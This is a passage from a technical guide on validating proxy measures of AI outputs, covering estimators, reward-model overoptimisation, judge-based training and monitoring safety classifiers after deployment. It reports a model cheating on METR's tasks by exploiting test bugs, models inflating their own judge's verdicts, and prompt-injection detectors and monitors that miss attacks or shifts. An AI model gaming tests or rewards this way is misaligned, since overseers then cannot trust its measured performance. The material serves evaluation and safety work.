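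An interval for ΔJ that includes zero can also mislead. On the mathematics questions, both judges had such an interval, and Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points. Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals for the difference excluded zero. PPI++ put it behind by less than one point, with intervals that included the true difference.

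### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends first on where the labels come from, and then on J:

| Labels available | Estimating one rate | Comparing two models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from each setting being measured | PPI++, or a fitted curve with the same kind of correction if the proxy gives scores | PPI++ with separate labels for each model |
| Older labels, and probably only prevalence has changed | Rogan–Gladen, if J is high | Rogan–Gladen, if checks on both models show similar sensitivity and specificity |
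| Older labels, and the wording, model or prompts have changed | No estimate without new labels | No estimate without new labels for both models |
| No labels | Only the share flagged, described as such | No claim about which model has the higher rate |

When the labels come from the setting itself, a low J does little harm, because PPI++ then gives nearly the same answer as the labels alone. Evaluators still need enough labels for their purpose. When comparing two models, they should calculate the interval by resampling whole questions, keeping both models' answers together, since some questions are hard for both.

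Without such labels, J matters far more. Neither Fiedler nor Lee and colleagues give a universal minimum for it. If the interval for J comes close to zero, Rogan–Gladen can return almost any value, so evaluators should not use it. If J is below about 0.7 and readers could label outputs from the use setting instead, the same number of labels will usually give a more precise estimate.

Before reporting a Rogan–Gladen estimate, evaluators should also recalculate it with other plausible error rates. When the phrase rule flags 5.85% of responses, a specificity of 0.94 gives an estimate of zero, 0.95 gives 1% and 0.96 gives 2.2%. If evaluators cannot tell which of these specificities is correct, they should not publish 1% as the refusal rate. They can still report an upper limit. If sensitivity is at least 0.90, no more than 5.85/0.90, or 6.5%, of the responses were refusals, even if every flag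 was correct. If plausible error rates change which model ranks first in a comparison, evaluators should report that they could not determine the order.

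## What happens when outputs are selected or trained by the proxy

Besides classifying outputs, developers use proxies to decide which outputs people see, by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, or to train a model to produce outputs that score well. Both uses cause a distribution shift. An output can score highly because it is good or because the proxy is wrong about it, so selecting for high scores also selects for the proxy's errors. Error rates measured before selection will usually be too low for the selected outputs.

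### Two worked examples

Suppose a proxy wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, and an evaluator looking for harmful behaviour generates 50 outputs from a model that never produces any. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. False flags accumulate in the same way when evaluators count a jailbreak as successful if the proxy flags any of several responses, as in the studies that Nguyen and colleagues examined. If the 50 outputs are nearly identical, the proxy will tend to be right or wrong about all of them, and the probability may be closer to 2%.

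The second example uses a score. Let each output's score equal its true quality plus an independent error, with both normally distributed around 0 and equally variable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality at a given score, which in this case is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = score / 2.

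On average, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has a score of 3.55 but a quality of only 1.77, both measured in standard deviations of quality. Selecting by score still helps, but selecting by true quality would have achieved an average quality of 2.51.

This reassuring result depends on the errors being normal. Errors have heavy tails if very large ones are much more common than a normal distribution allows. As a simple case, suppose a score equals quality exactly for 99% of outputs, but a fault adds somewhere between 10 and 1,000 points to the other 1%, regardless of their quality. A faulty output then beats every sound one, so selection improves quality only when no candidate is faulty:

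| Outputs to choose from | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: quality | Rare huge errors: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With normally distributed errors, quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but so does the gap between score and quality. With rare huge errors, quality peaks at about 1.5 with around 25 candidates and then falls back to the average. Other heavy-tailed errors have a similar effect if their tails are much heavier than those of quality, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from error.

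Ordinary validation could easily miss the fault, because a random sample of 100 labelled outputs has a 37% chance of containing no faulty output. In a trial with only ten candidates, the faulty score would even look better than the one with normal errors.

### True reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with reward models, trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the GPT-3 model so that its responses score higher.

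They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how fast that benefit erodes. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its initial value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it on values up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit to data they had already seen.

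Normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in quality, since quality would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's judgments and those of real people, so it may understate the problem in practice.

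*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question with newer models, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified theory, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true quality cannot exceed

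σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further selection cannot help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are best. For best-of-n, this means that n can usefully grow at most in proportion to M. The theory doesn't provide a usable limit for a particular system, because nobody knows p.

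When Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward grew roughly with √(ln M). For their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which formula is right. Under either formula, each further improvement requires a much larger increase in data.

### Text that still looks toxic after detoxification

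Before these experiments, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had found a related problem with human raters. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, and tried three ways to reduce it in a language model: removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, filtering the model's outputs with a separate classifier, and using a separate classifier to steer the text as it was generated. Without these methods, 87% of toxic prompts led to at least one high-scoring continuation in 25 attempts. Combining methods reduced this to as little as 8%.

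Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic on average, but they disagreed with many of the remaining high scores. After strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives, even though its scores are meant to be probabilities of toxicity. The gap between the scores and the human ratings widened as detoxification became stronger.

Part of this is the effect of lower prevalence on precision, but the remaining errors were systematic. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the score down further could therefore suppress harmless text about gay people. The filtered models had also become worse at predicting text about women and some ethnic minorities, so the proxy's errors had probably already affected what they learned.

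### Judges as the target of optimisation

Many developers now use general language models as judges instead of training a reward model for the purpose. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts. A Qwen model with four billion parameters answered school mathematics questions, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. An answer key that played no part in the training provided the reference labels:

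| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Youden's J (one run) | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, but specificity fell from 0.35 to 0.09. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would put the trained model's accuracy at around 90%, almost the same as the uncorrected figure.

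The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, because those are the only answers it can wrongly accept. Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy was much higher and the gap was only about 9 percentage points. The 74-point gap therefore shows what can happen with a model that is often wrong, and is not typical of capable models on easy questions. Repeating the training with a Gemma model inflated the judge's verdicts in three of five runs.

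When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. This short training had little effect on accuracy with either reward, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward doesn't prove that a model can't learn from a judge's verdicts. The comparison is still useful because the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated when the reward came from the answer key.

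Selection had a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted rose from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The arithmetic in the first worked example explains much of the rise in acceptance, since a judge that sees 16 programs will usually accept at least one.

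Other experiments have found real gains. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges chose among up to 40 answers to open-ended questions, and a separate, larger model graded the choices. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40, with no sign of a decline. The grader may share some of the judges' errors, especially since one judge came from the same model family. The gains are compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose curves also rise at first.

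A standard validation result may be a poor guide to how much selection will help. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, as it did for the signals of code correctness that Campos and colleagues tested. Selecting responses by GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

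One reason was that GPT-5 gave the same score to two responses to the same prompt about two thirds of the time. In a separate test on pairs of responses, having it compare the two directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. That test included some very easy pairs, and Landesberg warns that direct comparison did not always help as much with four candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly found that judges were less accurate at picking out a verified result when it appeared with several flawed alternatives than with one. Some drop is inevitable, since a judge that is right in 90% of pairs would prefer the verified result to all five alternatives only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

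### Passing the tests and solving the task

A capable model can find ways to pass an automatic test without solving the task, even though such tests seem safer than judges because they run a program instead of assessing how convincing it looks.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. On METR's usual setup, it detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

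| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these treatments measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it passed by cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Undetected cheating would count as success in all three rows. METR does not regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement. It also thinks that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

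Tests can also fail correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name missing from the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't requested, and 5.1% had other problems.

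OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs, and tasks with faulty tests are especially likely to meet that criterion. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the full benchmark. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit.

Even so, flaws in 16% of tasks matter a lot when scores are high. The best published score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 tasks unsolved, and further progress would depend heavily on passing tests that reject reasonable solutions. A model can pass such tests if it saw the expected solution in training, and OpenAI found that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score may therefore reflect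 more exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most obvious safeguard is to measure the final result with a second proxy that wasn't used in selection or training. If the first proxy's score rises while the second's stays flat, the improvement is probably not real. The safeguard requires evaluators to build and validate two proxies whose errors differ. Using a judge from another company may not be enough. In Zhou's main experiment, a Gemma judge not used in training accepted 76% of wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained a model against all three judges together, that figure rose to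 73%.

Zhou got much better results by having the original judge solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer, then accept that answer only if it matched the judge's own. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it would be of little use for judging essays. A similar method on the programming problems helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse. Developers also have to keep the second proxy out of later decisions, because if they use it to choose between training runs, they are selecting by its errors too.

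Human labels give more direct evidence, provided they come from a random sample of the outputs left after selection. A few dozen labels can reveal a large failure. Among 50 answers from Zhou's trained model, the judge would accept about 47, but only about 10 would be correct. Detecting smaller differences takes more labels, and every new round of training requires a fresh sample.

Careful review of difficult outputs also takes a lot of work and can fail. OpenAI's audit required at least 828 individual reviews. Before the benchmark's release, three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,100 reviews, and the flawed tasks still ended up in it. A convincing answer can also mislead people, so labellers may need an answer key or time to check the details.

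Developers can also use new labels to retrain the proxy during optimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total distance d over k rounds, with a new proxy for each round, would add βd ln k to the true reward. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, but did not test this. The final measurement needs separate labels, because those used for retraining are no longer an independent check.

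The simplest safeguard is to limit the selection pressure by choosing from fewer candidates or stopping training earlier, but this also gives up real improvements. In the example with normal errors, choosing from 10 outputs instead of 1,000 lowers average quality from 2.29 to 1.09. In the example with rare huge errors, the same limit prevents the gain from disappearing. A penalty on KL divergence is a common way to limit training, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked much like stopping early and gave no better true reward at the same divergence. A divergence limit set for one method also doesn't carry over to another, since reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain.

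To find a suitable limit on the number of candidates, a team can label samples of the outputs selected from, say, 4, 16 and 64 of them and see where quality stops improving. The best setting's measured quality will probably be slightly inflated by chance, so the team should measure it again on a fresh sample.

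## Re-checking the proxy while it is in use

A proxy that passed every test before release can fail later because models, users and policies keep changing. Evaluators then have thousands of new outputs and proxy labels, but usually no new reference labels. They can sometimes detect a failure from the outputs alone, but some failures can't be detected this way.

### Two worlds with the same outputs

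Consider the earlier proxy for harmful answers, which flagged 600 of 10,000 outputs. An estimated 420 of the flagged outputs were harmful, as were 140 of the unflagged ones. Suppose a later batch has the same totals, except that 500 of the unflagged outputs now explain how to disable a new car alarm. In world A, the manufacturer has already fixed the weakness, so the instructions don't work. In world B, they do. If the definition counts only correct instructions as harmful, the results are as follows:

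| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 600 | 600 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 420 | 420 |
| Harmful answers missed | 140 | 640 |
| Prevalence | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Every text, proxy label and score is the same in both worlds, so any statistic evaluators calculate from them is also the same. A monitor that raises an alarm in world B would therefore raise the same alarm in world A.

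The category here depends on a fact outside the text, but a similar problem arises with refusals, which readers can recognise from the text alone. If a chatbot starts to decline by saying "Let's look at something else", and no such response was in the validation sample, the monitoring software has no data on how readers would label it. A reader could label it in seconds, whereas checking the alarm instructions takes an expert.

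Suppose evaluators know everything about the validation setting and have unlimited unlabelled outputs from the use setting. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, the evaluators can work out a classifier's accuracy in the use setting only if this information leaves a single possible P(Z | X), the probability of the category given the text. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

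One way to make the estimate possible is to assume that P(Z | X) has not changed and that every kind of text in the use setting also occurred in validation. Evaluators can then reweight their validation results to match the new mixture of texts. For example, if a proxy errs on 2% of short responses and 10% of long ones, and the share of long responses rises from 20% to 60%, the overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. This works only if length accounts for every relevant change in the texts. A new way of declining violates the assumption, because the validation sample contained no such text.

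Alternatively, evaluators can assume label shift, in which P(X | Z) stays fixed, and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. But that assumption rules out any fall in sensitivity or specificity, which is often what evaluators want to detect.

The two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. When the phrase rule flagged 585 of 10,000 responses, keeping its sensitivity and specificity fixed implied an error rate of 5.1%. Keeping its old precision and miss rate fixed, which is the same as fixing P(Z | X) with the flag as the only feature, implied 3.0%. Unlabelled outputs can occasionally refute an assumption. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the rule should always flag between 5% and 90% of outputs, so a share of 2% in a large batch would show that something had changed. A share within that range, such as 6%, would not rule out a change.

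### What the usual warning signs reveal

Evaluators can still watch for signs that often accompany a failure:

| Warning sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | A change in prevalence, or a burst of false flags | New harmful answers that the proxy passes, and changes that cancel out |
| Text features | New topics, languages, styles or lengths | Changes in the category with no change in wording |
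| The proxy's confidence | More borderline outputs | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement between proxies | Errors that only one proxy makes | Errors that they share |

The share of responses flagged is the easiest measure to monitor, but it can stay the same while the proxy misses more cases. If the prevalence of refusals doubles from 10% to 20% while the phrase rule's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to about 0.48, the rule still flags 13.5% of responses.

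A fall in the proxy's confidence, meaning how close its scores are to 0 or 1, is a natural warning sign. Garg and colleagues use confidence to estimate accuracy. If a classifier is right on 90% of validation examples, their method finds the confidence level that 90% of the validation examples exceed. If only 80% of new examples exceed that level, the method estimates an accuracy of 80%. In their tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts. The method counts confident mistakes as correct, and such mistakes can be common. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated changes in the embeddings that a safety classifier takes as input. At the largest change, only 36% of its high-confidence verdicts were correct.

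In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, which is text with an instruction meant to redirect a model. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset, then applied it unchanged to other datasets. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. Yet wherever there were enough misses to measure, their average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00.

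The design accounts for much of this confidence. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack scored below 0.028 and the detectors' confidence that it was safe could not have been below 0.97. Still, the missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007, so they were not borderline. The experiment shows that a confident pass from these detectors is weak evidence of safety. It does not show that the shift made the detectors overconfident, because they were just as confident in their misses on the original dataset.

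Biswas also reports that one detector had a calibration error of 0.062 over all texts but 0.907 on the attacks alone, and takes this to mean that the usual measure hid a severe failure. But the error on attacks is roughly the average distance between an attack's score and 1, which can be large even when the scores are well calibrated. About 7% of the texts were attacks, so a detector that scored every text 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated but have an error of 0.93 on attacks. Biswas's detector caught 47 of the 60 attacks because its threshold was so low. Calibration error averaged over all texts does reveal little about a rare category, but the share of attacks missed is a better measure of the danger than the calibration error on attacks.

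Changes in the text can be equally misleading. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the original attacks from those in three other sets, and its AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 for all three. Yet the detectors missed 1% to 14% of attacks in one of these sets and 69% to 97% in another, so how different the text looked did not predict how badly they would do. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly warns that features and predictions can drift without any loss of performance.

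Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, compared automated text features with human judgement. They had 47 people rate how faithfully ten language models' responses to 62 questions preserved the content of an expert's answer, for a total of 29,140 ratings. The features included similarity of meaning, shared words and relative length. In cross-validation, every predictive model built on these features did worse than always predicting the average rating. A combined similarity score correlated only weakly (0.13) with human-judged deviation, and in the wrong direction, since responses that scored as more similar received slightly worse ratings.

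The study used "drift" to mean distance from one reference answer, not change over time as its title suggests. A good response that took another approach could receive a low rating. The raters also collected the responses, so they may have recognised some models even though the rating sheets hid the names. The results are a reason to distrust similarity to a stored answer as a measure of quality, but they cannot show whether the same features would detect a later decline in one model.

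A second proxy can reveal errors that only the first one makes. In Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a second classifier flagged 37 of 49 harmful inputs altered to evade the first. But where both classifiers already judged the content harmful, disagreement between them flagged only 1 case in 50. Disagreement also can't reveal errors that the proxies share, such as those of the judges that mostly agreed with one another but not with people.

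### How well alarms work in tests

Leong also tested an alarm that compares the distribution of a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. It detected 86.8% of the changes without going off on a matching unchanged stream. However, the reference texts were harmless and the new ones were mostly harmful, so the alarm may have responded to the increase in harmful content, and the result does not show that it can detect a loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative texts.

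Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to monitor errors more directly by training small predictors on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong. They used separate predictors for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The monitor raised an alarm when the number of likely errors stayed above its usual level.

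To test it, they mixed in examples from ten categories of harm that the predictors had not seen, one category at a time, raising each category's share of the traffic from 0 to 30% over the course of 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 items from the new category would already have arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with unchanged traffic. A simple comparison of score distributions also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic, but with no false alarms in 90 runs.

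When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another, two of the later ones never triggered an alarm. By then the reference traffic already contained the earlier harmful categories, and the new ones did not raise the monitored counts. Because outputs were labelled only after an alarm, no labels showed whether the new categories had done any harm. Evaluators therefore need to label some outputs on a regular schedule, even when no monitor raises an alarm.

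### Designing a labelled audit

A random sample of flagged outputs can detect a fall in precision. Suppose the validated precision is 0.90 and the team wants to know if it falls to 0.80. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the sample size is approximately

n = [(1.645√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842√(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.90 − 0.80)]² ≈ 69,

or about 70 flagged outputs. In practice, the team would raise an alarm if at least 12 of the 70 flags were wrong. The probability of this is 4.4% if precision is still 0.90 and 77% if it has fallen to 0.80. Detecting a fall to 0.85 would take about 250 labels.

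These probabilities apply to a single audit. Over twelve monthly audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 42%, so it makes sense to label a second sample after an alarm before changing anything.

Missed cases are much more expensive to find. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged outputs belongs to the category, the number of random outputs that gives a 95% chance of including at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994,

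or about 3,000. If readers recognise only 80% of such cases, the number rises to about 3,740. Finding a single case also says little about the rate. One case in 3,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. Yet even this miss rate matters when the category is rare, since 10 misses among 10,000 unflagged outputs, beside 20 correct flags, mean a sensitivity of only 0.67.

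Targeted sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 100,000 unflagged outputs contain 100 missed cases, and a second proxy picks out the 5,000 most suspicious outputs, which include 80 of the missed cases. Missed cases make up 1.6% of this group, so about 190 labels are enough for a 95% chance of finding one.

But the second proxy reduces the number of labels needed only if it detects the new failure. If it selects these cases no more often than chance, labelling 190 outputs has only a 17% chance of finding one. Finding no missed cases in a targeted sample also provides no evidence about the other 95,000 outputs. Estimating the total number of missed cases still requires a weighted sample from all the unflagged outputs.

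The first proxy's score may be a poor guide to which outputs are suspicious. Sandoval and Topcu compared predictors that used only the classifier's confidence with predictors that used its internal state. In every comparison, the confidence-only version caught fewer of the harmful items that the classifier had passed. Users' complaints may reveal cases far from the threshold.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces human labeling in another way, by combining a few human labels with labels from a second model. In a simulation where the questions became too hard for the monitored model, this method shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate second models gave tighter estimates.

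### Events that call for a new validation

Some changes justify a new validation even if no alarm has sounded:

| Event | What may change | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Wording, and how common the category is | Label new flagged and unflagged outputs |
| New version of the judge | Verdicts on the same text | Rerun the judge on the stored labelled sample |
| Changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Phrases that appear in ordinary answers | Check specificity under the new prompt |
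| New language or user group | Topics, wording and what counts as harmful | Label a separate sample for that group |
| Changed policy | The category itself | Relabel stored outputs under the new definition |

Running a new judge on the stored sample needs no new labels, but it cannot detect changes in the outputs. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update and checking them against labelled data. That makes sense for the classifiers it studied, which use embeddings that an update can alter even if the text stays the same. A proxy that uses only text may still work after an update, so it is reasonable to test it first and retrain it only if it fails.

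### Choosing a response

If the proxy fails, moving the threshold helps only if the score still ranks outputs well. Biswas found both cases on the same set of attacks. A language model used as a judge had an AUC of 0.909, but at its old threshold it missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. ProtectAI-v2, one of the three detectors, had an AUC of 0.424. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99% of the attacks.

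If the flags still carry information and the team mainly needs a total, it can re-estimate the error rates or correct the total with the audit labels. If the ranking has failed, the proxy needs retraining or replacement. Sandoval and Topcu tested a more limited form of retraining that updated only their small predictors, with up to four attempts and 300 new labels for each. In 79 of 100 cases, the updated system met their standard, which allowed sensitivity to fall by at most 5 percentage points from its level before the change and the false-flag rate to rise by at most 5 points.

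That success rate probably overstates how much the updates helped. The accepted update raised sensitivity in only 44 of the 79 cases, and each measurement of sensitivity had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so chance could easily decide whether a system passed. Thirteen cases never met the standard, even when Sandoval and Topcu used all the labelled data they had. They also simulated the changes and used a language model's verdicts as reference labels.

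A team can also narrow its claim about where a proxy works. If the proxy works in English but fails in Japanese, the team can keep using it for English outputs and have people label a sample of the Japanese ones. Retiring the proxy is better if its J is near zero or if keeping it validated costs more than labelling a random sample directly.

### A specimen validation record

A validation record states where the error rates came from and what would make them out of date. This fictional example uses the earlier figures for the harmful-answer proxy:

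| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target category | Answers with specific, correct information that would help someone cause harm (guide version 2) |
| Proxy | Judge model J-4, prompt version 7, threshold 0.5 |
| Validation setting | 10,000 English responses from chatbot version 3.1, June 2026 |
| Reference labels | Two trained readers who saw the request, with a third for disputes; kappa 0.78 |
| Sample | 300 of 600 flagged outputs and 940 of 9,400 unflagged outputs, chosen at random |
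| Precision | 70% (95% interval 65% to 75%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.84) |
| Specificity | About 0.98 |
| Weakest group found | Answers over 500 words: 35 of 60 flags correct |
| Approved use | Estimating monthly totals, with correction from new labels |
| Excluded uses | Blocking answers without review; other languages; ranking different chatbots |
| Monthly audit | 140 random flagged outputs and 600 random unflagged outputs |
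| Alarm | At least 52 wrong flags or at least 15 missed cases |
| New validation required | Any change to the chatbot, judge, system prompt, languages, user groups or policy |
| If an alarm is confirmed | Suspend published totals and check the ranking before moving the threshold |

The audit sizes differ from the earlier examples because this proxy starts with a precision of 70%, and about 1.5% of the outputs it leaves unflagged are misses. The flagged sample has roughly a 78% chance of detecting a drop in precision to 60%, and the unflagged sample has roughly a 79% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate. Each sample has about a 4% chance of a false alarm each month. If the developer releases chatbot version 3.2, the June figures still apply to version 3.1, but the team needs new labels before it can publish corrected totals for the new version.
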